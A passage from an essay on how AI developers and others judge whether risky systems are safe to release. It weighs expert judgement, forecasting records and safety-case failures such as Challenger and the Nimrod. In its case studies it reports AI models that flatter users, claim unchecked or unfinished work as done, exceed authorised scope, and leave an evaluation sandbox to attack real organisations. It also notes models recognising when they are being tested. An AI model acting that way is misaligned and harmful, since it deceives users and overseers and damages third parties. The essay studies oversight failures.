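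By April the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model would now meet it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because of a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, and that it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

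An approver who reports being "less confident" is admitting a limit, which is better than false certainty. But the phrase could mean a fall from 99% to 97% or from 80% to 55%. Without a number, nobody can later check whether the approver was well calibrated, and no particular drop in confidence obliges the company to act.

For Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic gave outsiders more to examine. It again relied most on its own daily use of the model, but supported this with failures found in a sample of 886 uses. In 41 of those uses the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it claimed to have finished or verified work when it had not. Anthropic also cited an index of the model's abilities and unpublished measures of how much AI was speeding up its research.

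The failures are more useful than a poll because a reader can look at an example and judge whether a competent researcher would do the same. But Claude itself found the failures in the sample, and it may have overlooked others. Anthropic also didn't report how often its human researchers make unchecked guesses, so the 41 cases (4.6% of the sample) don't show how far the model is from replacing them.

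Staff have also disagreed about such judgements. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a decision to raise a risk level in Anthropic's August 2026 report "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An approver should want to know about such disagreement, because a single published rating, such as "low", looks the same whether everyone agreed on it or half of those involved argued for a higher one.

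### Predictions beside results

Anthropic's staff gave answers that nobody scored. Other experts have made predictions about AI that researchers could compare with what happened.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. Before seeing any results, 12 of the project's collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, predicted what would happen. They knew how the researchers would set up the agents but not the research questions.

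| Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would the paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | Median chance of 30% | The authors rejected both |
| Would the agents produce minor findings of interest? | Median chance of 60% | Yes |
| Would the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 expected this | Yes |
| Would it get stuck on errors it couldn't fix? | 9 of 11 expected this | No, apart from one software bug that the researchers fixed |
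| Would the paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 expected this | Both papers broke the page limit |

The median forecasts in the first two rows have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16, both better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would score. These are only two questions about two papers, and the respondents disagreed widely, so some must have done worse than the median.

Kirgis and colleagues also report that respondents had low confidence in their predictions, which was appropriate, since many of the results were not what they had expected. This is some evidence that people who study AI can recognise when a question is hard. But they might be less modest about approving their own employer's model, where admitting doubt could delay a release.

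The respondents were most clearly wrong about engineering. Most expected the agents to get stuck, but the agents repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The agents did lack judgement about research, as most respondents had foreseen. An approver with the same expectations would have been right that the model couldn't replace a researcher but would have underrated its ability to do long technical work alone. That error could matter a great deal for a risk such as cyberattacks.

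The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, has found larger errors in the same direction. In a 2022 tournament, both AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records thought it very unlikely that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk found a mistake with more direct consequences for safety. Most of the experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving only after 2030. Later testing suggested that a model had already done so in April 2025. The same experts thought a model this capable would make a deadly human-caused epidemic several times more likely. If the test result is right, their estimate of the current risk was too low by their own reasoning, because they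 had assumed such a model was years away.

An approver can't correct for all these errors with one rule. The developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI was helping them, while the forecasters underestimated what it would soon be able to do. Telling experts to assume that models are more capable would improve the forecasts but make the developers' estimates worse. A company would need to keep a separate record for each kind of judgement, with enough scored answers in each to show a consistent error.

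### Do the least skilled reviewers overrate themselves most?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overrated their own performance the most. They argued that noticing one's own mistakes in a task takes much the same skills as doing it well. If this applies to safety reviewers, those who miss the most faults would also be the least likely to ask for help.

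Luck can produce the same pattern, though. If 100 equally skilled reviewers each searched for 20 planted faults, their scores would differ only by chance. Suppose they all guessed that they did better than 60% of the group. The lowest-scoring quarter would really have done better than about 12% on average, so they would overrate themselves by about 48 percentage points. The highest-scoring quarter would have done better than about 88%, so they would underrate themselves by about 28. A graph would seem to show that the lowest-scoring reviewers lack insight into their own ability, even though all 100 have the same skill and gave the same answer.

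Reviewers differ in skill, but their test scores also depend partly on luck. People with very low scores are more likely than others to have been unlucky, so they tend to do better on a second test, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Their bad luck on the first test can make them seem more overconfident than they are. A tester can reduce this problem by using half of the planted faults to identify the weakest reviewers and the other half to measure how much they overrate themselves. If luck causes half of the variation in scores, a group that finds 20 percentage points fewer faults than average in the first half will find only about 10 points fewer in the second, and some of its apparent overconfidence will disappear.

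Two parts of the original claim still hold despite this objection. First, luck doesn't explain why people can be overconfident on average. The reviewers in the example guess that they beat 60% of the group, but the average reviewer can beat only about half of it. Second, there is evidence that weaker performers have slightly less insight into their own performance. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) used large experiments and a statistical model that allowed for luck, and found that people who did badly were somewhat worse at telling which of their answers were correct.

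A company therefore shouldn't assume that less confident reviewers are better. It can learn more by asking each reviewer for a probability with every judgement and checking whether they are more confident when right than when wrong.

AI assistance may change the pattern again. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, people who solved logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help did better than a comparison group without AI, but overestimated how well they had done. The usual difference in self-assessment between weak and strong performers disappeared, and people who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

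That last result is worrying for AI companies, whose reviewers know a lot about AI and increasingly work with it. Short logic problems are very different from safety cases, so the result may not carry over. A company could test this by giving its reviewers safety cases with planted faults, some to check with an AI assistant and some without. Before they saw their scores, the reviewers would estimate how many of the faults they had found.

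## What do known approval decisions show?

Companies and official inquiries have described a few approval decisions in enough detail to show what the approvers knew and what they overlooked. Most of these decisions became known because something went wrong, so they can show how approvals fail but not how often.

### GPT-4o and the uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

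OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that the company had before the release. (*Sycophancy* is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.)

| Evidence | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. |
| Safety tests | Nothing that blocked the release | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users. |
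| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. |
| Experts chatting with the model | Some felt it was "slightly" off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. |

The approvers considered whether to hold back OpenAI's update because of the testers' misgivings, even though the measurements looked good. They released it because the trial users liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

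The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had partly trained the new version on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company's trials count the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in such a trial. The testers were judging the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, so their unease deserved more weight than it got.

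### What rule would have done better?

OpenAI has since promised to block launches because of qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. If the company blocked launches over every vague worry, it would also block many harmless updates.

In a hypothetical set of 100 updates, 10 have a serious fault in their behaviour. Testers feel uneasy about 7 of the 10 faulty updates and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so 21% of the 34 updates that worry them are faulty. If releasing a faulty update is nine times as harmful as blocking a sound one, the company should block any update with more than a 10% chance of a fault, which includes all 34. If it is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 33%, and the company should release all 34, including the 7 faulty ones.

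A better rule would be to delay the release for a few days and find out what is bothering the testers. They could write down the answers that felt wrong, and a colleague could turn those into a test. For GPT-4o, that might have meant describing 50 foolish plans to the old and new versions and counting how often each praised them. If such a check costs a tenth as much as a bad release and exposes 80% of faults, checking all 34 updates would cost as much as 3.4 bad releases and prevent 5.6.

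The rule still misses the three faulty updates that nobody worried about, so it can't replace broader tests. Its value also depends on how often testers are uneasy about sound updates, and OpenAI doesn't report how they felt about earlier updates. If the company recorded each worry before release and what happened afterwards, it could measure its testers' hit and false alarm rates.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of scoring a refusal

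On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the company's tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

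The approvers had to weigh this against a real improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task. The two results may be connected, because an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also ignore limits. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by refusing approval. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, as thezvi points out, and OpenAI could use the same base model for later versions.

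Nobody can say whether the refusal was right, because no customer will ever use GPT-6.1 Astra and any harm it would have done can't be observed. By contrast, OpenAI could see within days that the GPT-4o release had gone badly.

Outsiders can still question the quality of the tests behind the refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, never exceeded its authorised scope in a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in simulated cyberattacks, where GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

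Both results can be correct, because the tasks were different. The institute also tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have recognised the simulation. But OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, and what "worse than the predecessor" means depends on whether the predecessor's failure rate was 0% or 29%.

Another check is whether OpenAI held its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the same standard before releasing it on 17 November. In safety documentation quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be much milder. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its good results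 harder to trust.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and that its rival Anthropic was days from going public. This doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards for release, but the company could show whether it did by publishing all three models' scores on the same tests.

OpenAI could also partly test whether its refusal was right. It could give outside testers GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without revealing which was which, and let them design new tests of honesty and scope. If the refused model did no worse than the released one, then probably either the refusal was a false alarm or the later release was a mistake.

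### The test environment that nobody checked

Anthropic tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks by asking them to break into fictional companies' computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It runs these tests without the safeguards that protect its public products, to find out what the models can do. The company acknowledges that this is safe only if the models cannot get out of the test environment.

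On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three models had reached the internet during its cybersecurity evaluations and broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). One model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

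Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access, and told the models so. Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, did not know about the open connection either. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and cites no test that either ran to confirm the isolation. The evidence for the most important safety claim therefore seems to have been each company's belief about what the other had done.

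Anthropic lists three checks that could have helped: validating every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs during them, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. The first would probably have taken the least effort. In at least one environment the connection was direct, so an engineer could have found it by trying to load an outside web page.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute. The break-ins happened in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed. Staff would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six.

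The first break-ins happened in April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start looking on 23 July, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The evidence had been available for up to three months.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is its own judgement, though it said it was discussing an independent review with METR. In all four runs that attacked one of the organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but never stopped for that reason, which counts against Anthropic's view.

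### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

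The people who worked on the safety case treated it as paperwork, because they widely assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway". But even 30 years without a fatal fire would have been weak evidence. By the rule of three, such a record is compatible with a fleet-wide risk of a fatal fire of up to about 10% a year. Earlier incidents should also have served as a "wake up call", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

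Several organisations had a chance to find the faults. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that BAE Systems, a defence company, drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and that another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge. Much of that work was collecting old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. The wing commander who signed off the case had "failed to check carefully", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

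Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK MAA, the military aviation regulator set up after his review.

### Challenger and the thousandfold disagreement

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

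Estimates for the shuttle's main engines show that the split was less tidy than that.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA's own engineers at Marshall reported to managers whose estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower than theirs. The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate closer to the managers' than to the Marshall engineers', so technical knowledge alone didn't make people cautious.

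The shuttle's 24 past flights without a loss gave the managers little support, because that record was likely whether the risk of loss was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 per flight. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% at the higher risk and almost 100% at the lower one.

Damage on those flights was much more informative. Gas had eroded the O-rings on some earlier missions, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion. If engineers found a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, they would have learned that they don't understand the bridge, not that it is three times as strong as it needs to be.

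Feynman also found that NASA had gradually loosened its rules for the engines' turbine blades. Under the original rule, two samples had to run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. After engineers found cracks at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at that same time. Officials also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only completely broken blades. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but the evidence was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades.

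### Pressures that recur

In several of these cases, people assumed that a system was safe until somebody proved otherwise. The Nimrod's long service and the shuttle's earlier flights encouraged this assumption. The people who approved GPT-4o took the testers' doubts more seriously, but they still gave favourable measurements more weight than a concern nobody had investigated.

People also relied on checks they thought somebody else had made. Adding approvers doesn't necessarily solve this. According to thezvi, OpenAI's new guidelines for training its most advanced models list three people who must approve: the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would like to add the board and technical staff. If three approvers work independently and each catches half of all serious faults, together they catch 88%. If the second and third simply trust the first, they catch 50%,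 and each can feel less responsible because two others have signed.

These accounts contain little direct evidence of deadline pressure, although it is a common explanation for bad approvals. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its explanation of the GPT-4o release, and it refused to approve GPT-6.1 Astra despite a planned launch date. The closest example is Feynman's remark that NASA needed to keep the turbine limit high because one of Challenger's engines would be very close to that limit by the end of the flight.

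### Were the warnings clear at the time?

A pressure that appears in every failure may be just as common in successes. For example, if 95% of releases have tight deadlines and deadlines make no difference to the outcome, investigators who study five failures would still find a tight deadline in all five about 77% of the time.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people see a decision. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had learned how a historical event ended thought the ending had been easier to predict, an error called *hindsight bias*. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated a related error, *outcome bias*, in which people rate the same decision as better when it happens to turn out well.

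Both hindsight bias and outcome bias could affect OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Looking back, the company wrote that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important". Before the release, though, testers had said only that the model felt slightly off, and nobody had connected this with sycophancy. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. That would have been a fault even if the update had turned out well. Anthropic's failure to verify that its test environment was isolated was also a fault regardless of the outcome.

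Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the Nimrod's loss. Hindsight makes this harder to accept with confidence, because someone who knows where a fire started also knows where to look for the risk. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that he found problems in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases. Most of the systems they covered presumably never had a disaster, so a poor safety case does not reliably predict failure, though it is still a bad reason to approve a system.

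The evidence about the shuttle is stronger. Feynman interviewed engineers after the explosion, which may have made them more pessimistic, but the record of earlier rockets also suggested that the risk was high. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, and he thought a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable even with special care. He also found that the rules for the main engines had been loosened. Those engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so the accident hadn't led him to that fault.

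The shuttle's later record also fits the engineers' estimate far better than the managers'. NASA flew the shuttle another 110 times after Challenger and lost one more, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was about 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and about 0.1% if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The engineers' estimate fits better even though NASA had improved the shuttle after Challenger, which should have brought the risk closer to the managers' figure.

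AI companies could test whether the warnings before a failure were clear at the time or only seem clear in hindsight. An organiser would collect approval files as they stood on the day before release, some for systems that later failed and some for systems that did not. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would then estimate each system's chance of failure. If they rated the systems that failed as no more likely to fail than the others, the warnings were not as clear as they seem now. The files would need to include the doubts people had at the time. OpenAI asks for some of this in its new guidelines, including written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why.

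## Can reliable reviewers be picked in advance?

Testing candidates is a better way to choose a safety reviewer than looking for experience and a good reputation, as companies usually do, provided the test is long enough and resembles the job. Neither experience nor reputation strongly predicts how accurate a person's judgements are.

### Reputation and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether respected experts give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people who worked in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. The participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute. Each then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well everyone in the room, themselves included, would do on test questions. Finally, they answered 5 to 10 factual questions from their own field,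 discussed the answers and answered again.

In the table, a positive correlation with accuracy means that the people with higher ratings gave better answers.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation across the six workshops |
|---|---|
| Self-rating and colleagues' rating | 0.68 to 0.94 |
| Colleagues' rating and years of experience | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Colleagues' rating and accuracy, before discussion | −0.22 to 0.39 |
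| Colleagues' rating and accuracy, after discussion | −0.12 to 0.47 |

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were, and those experts also rated themselves highly. But none of the 12 correlations between colleagues' ratings and accuracy was statistically significant. Self-ratings are unlikely to predict accuracy much better, because they were so close to colleagues' ratings.

Reputation may still be a weak guide to accuracy. Each workshop had 25 people or fewer, so the correlation between the two had to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, and 0.55 in the smallest workshop. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation of just under 0.2 both before and after discussion, which narrowly misses significance. If that figure is right, an employer who always hired the better regarded of two candidates would get the more accurate one about 56% of the time. The true link could be somewhat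 stronger, because a test of 5 to 10 questions measures accuracy only roughly.

Other items on a CV have been no better at predicting who will judge well. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar exercise about the Great Barrier Reef, in which the 76 participants showed no clear difference in accuracy or calibration by age, title or type of employer. The 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report did seem better calibrated than the 22 who had not. But when researchers compare people in many ways, one difference may well appear by luck.

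Both studies asked for facts and figures, whereas a safety reviewer has to find faults. *Don't overthink it* reports an experiment closer to that job, in which experts checked diagrams of business processes for errors. The high-performing experts found errors no more often than the underperforming ones, but they were better at recognising diagrams that had no errors. Reviewers like that could easily earn a good reputation, because colleagues notice false alarms and rarely learn about missed faults. The more experienced of the six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case spotted problems sooner, but six people are too few to settle the question.

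### Cooke's method

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for doing this, the *classical model*, in the 1980s. It treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which the expert's answers to seed questions can support or undermine (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019).

1. Each expert answers every seed question with three numbers. For example, asked how many of 400 attacks on a chatbot will succeed, an expert might say 2, 6 and 15. This means that the expert sees a 5% chance of fewer than 2 successes, a 50% chance of fewer than 6 and a 95% chance of fewer than 15.
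2. The tester finds out the true answers and counts how many fall into each of the four ranges that these numbers create.
3. The tester scores each expert on calibration and on *informativeness*, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
4. The tester multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight.
5. The experts answer the question that the company really cares about, and the tester averages their answers using the weights.

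If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, the four ranges should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. The tester measures the distance from this pattern with

statistic = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected)

where Σ means adding up the four ranges, and an empty range adds nothing. Suppose an expert's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The statistic is then 2 × (4 ln 4 + 6 ln ⅔ + 6 ln ⅔ + 4 ln 4) ≈ 12.4.

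The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. This expert's score is about 0.006, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for 20 questions. The true answer fell outside the expert's 5% to 95% range on 8 of the 20 questions, when it should have done so on about 2, so the expert was badly overconfident.

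Calibration alone would reward vague answers. If an expert gives such wide ranges that no true answer ever falls outside them, and the answers split evenly around the middle value, the counts are 0, 10, 10 and 0. The calibration score is 0.24, which is respectable for answers that may be useless. Informativeness corrects for this. For each question, it is

informativeness = Σ p × ln(p / r)

where p is the probability the expert gave to a range (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%) and r is that range's share of all the plausible values. If plausible attack success rates run from 0% to 20%, an expert who answers 1%, 2% and 4% scores about 1.5. One who answers 1%, 8% and 18% scores about 0.03.

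The next table combines the two scores for three imaginary experts.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Vague | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.009 | 1% |

The overconfident expert gives the most precise answers but has almost no influence on the result. A plain average would give the same expert a third of the weight. Precision can't make up for poor calibration here because the calibration scores differ by a factor of about 160 and the informativeness scores by a factor of only 5.

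Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The case for using it is that so many experts fail. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. A company that picked one of those experts at random and trusted that expert's stated ranges would probably have been misled.

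### Does weighting beat a plain average?

The weighted combination did better than a plain average on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies. This is a weak test, because the weights were based on those same questions. An approver needs better answers to questions that nobody can check yet.

Researchers usually test this by holding back some seed questions, weighting the experts by their answers to the rest, and scoring the experts' combined answers on the questions held back. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, notes that various authors have tried this since the data became public in 2008. One, the decision analyst Robert Clemen, held back one question at a time and found no clear advantage for weighting.

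Cooke objected that Clemen's test was biased against weighting, and the overconfident expert in the table shows why. If the tester holds back a question whose answer fell outside the expert's range, the expert's calibration score on the other 19 rises from 0.006 to about 0.019. If the tester holds back one whose answer fell in either of the middle ranges, the score drops to about 0.004. The expert therefore gets about five times as much weight on the questions he or she gets wrong as on those whose answers fell in the middle ranges.

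Holding back half the questions reduces this problem but creates another, because ten questions are too few to tell good experts from bad ones. As a compromise, later researchers set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. The weighted combination had the better overall score in 26 of the 33 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

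But the overall score multiplies calibration by informativeness, and the weighted combination scored higher on informativeness because its ranges were much narrower than the plain average's. It was somewhat less well calibrated on the held-back questions. A company planning its budget might accept that trade-off, but an approver should be more careful, because a range that is too narrow may exclude the disaster the approver is supposed to consider.

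The size of the advantage also varies between studies. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* estimated the risk from two invasive fish in Lake Erie. Its weighting did somewhat worse on held-back questions than on the original ones but still beat the plain average.

There is stronger evidence that some experts really are better than others. When researchers randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels did not reproduce the differences in performance between the real experts. Testing can therefore identify people worth listening to, although it is unclear how much extra weight they deserve. Much of this research comes from Cooke and his co-authors, who have an interest in the method's success but have also published its weaker results.

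### How long does a good record last?

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, selected forecasters instead of weighting their forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. After each year, the project picked roughly the top 2% by Brier score, called them "superforecasters" and put them in teams with each other.

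As a group, the first year's winners increased their lead in the second year, even though some must have been lucky and regression to the mean should have reduced it. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between a forecaster's results in one year and the next at about 0.65, and report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year.

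Those two figures are inconsistent if only skill and luck affect scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.65, the top 2% would fall on average from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.6. That average would still be higher than about 94% of forecasters' scores, but only about 27% of the group would remain in the top 2%.

So something besides selection probably helped. The chosen forecasters worked in teams with other excellent ones, and the title may have made them try harder. An employer who copied only the selection should expect to get good people, but also expect their lead to shrink after the first test. That would still be better than what hiring on reputation achieved in the workshops.

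The volunteers also answered far more questions than a company could easily ask a safety reviewer. The table shows how often a candidate who finds 40% of serious faults would do at least as well on a test as one who finds 60%.

| Planted faults given to each candidate | Chance that the weaker one ties or wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 40 | 4% |

These figures assume that the faults are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help a reviewer find the next. With 20 candidates instead of two, the top score is even more likely to be partly due to luck. A company could use one set of faults to shortlist the best five candidates and a second set to choose among them.

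Finding forty faults in full-length safety cases would take far too long, since the DeepMind review alone took about four person-months. Candidates could instead review short extracts, each with one claim and its evidence. Extracts would be a weaker test of whether a candidate can spot contradictions between distant parts of a long document, so finalists should also review at least one complete case.

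### Seed questions for a safety reviewer

Burgman and colleagues recommend seed questions of the same kind as those the experts will answer in the real assessment. They suggest drawing them from unpublished results, past case studies, data from other places and hypothetical cases. They expected some experts to resist being tested, but only one of their 124 original participants refused to share estimates.

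For the imaginary chatbot, the questions could cover several parts of a reviewer's job.

| Task | Possible seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the grading | Of the 394 attacks graded as failures, how many will two chemists count as successes? | The chemists' own grades |
| Check a citation | Does this paper support the claim that the author bases on it? | Specialists who have read the whole paper |
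| Notice an omission | What does this argument need that is missing? | The tester, who deleted a definition or an assumption |
| Judge a safeguard | How many hours will a new red team need to get past this filter? | The red team's log |
| Assess an objection | Will the developer change its report in response to this criticism? | The revised report |

The last question is the weakest because only its answer depends on the developer's goodwill. A developer may make a change to avoid conflict, or refuse one that it ought to make.

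None of these questions tests the hardest step in the job, deciding whether good test results mean a catastrophe is unlikely. Cooke's method checks the 5% and 95% values, so an expert could pass and still be wrong by a factor of ten about a one-in-a-thousand risk. A tester would need about 300 independent questions to tell whether events that an expert puts at 0.1% actually happen 1% of the time, just as it takes about 300 approvals to detect a 1% failure rate.

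Skill at checkable questions may not carry over to this step. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler review research on experts and report that superior performance in one field transfers little to others. For example, a chess master's skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to the ability to detect fraud. So a person who forecasts elections well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a filter will stop a chemist.

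Superforecasters are a partial counterexample, since they did well on questions about many countries and subjects. Their habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and revising in small steps, could also help with a safety case. But the questions they did well on had answers within months, and few were about unprecedented events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, proven forecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The two groups also disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with a median estimate of about 0.4% among the forecasters and 3% among the experts. The forecasters' record on short-range questions is some reason to listen to them, but we can't tell from it which group is closer to the truth.

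Seed questions are therefore more useful for rejecting reviewers than for certifying them. If a reviewer's 90% ranges contain the answer to only 60% of questions about next week's tests, an approver has little reason to trust that reviewer's confidence about a rare disaster. Even when a reviewer passes, the approver should still ask for the reasons behind any very low estimate of risk.

### What the rules ask of AI auditors

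Governments have begun to set requirements for the people who audit AI companies. Three new American state laws, two in California and one in Illinois, deal with auditors' competence and independence.

| Law | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | The audit team must have the necessary "knowledge, skills, and abilities" between them. | Auditors can't have conflicting interests, audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. |
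| California's SB 813 | The state must consider whether an organisation has staff with "sufficient technical expertise". | The assessed company can't control the conclusions or make payment depend on them. |
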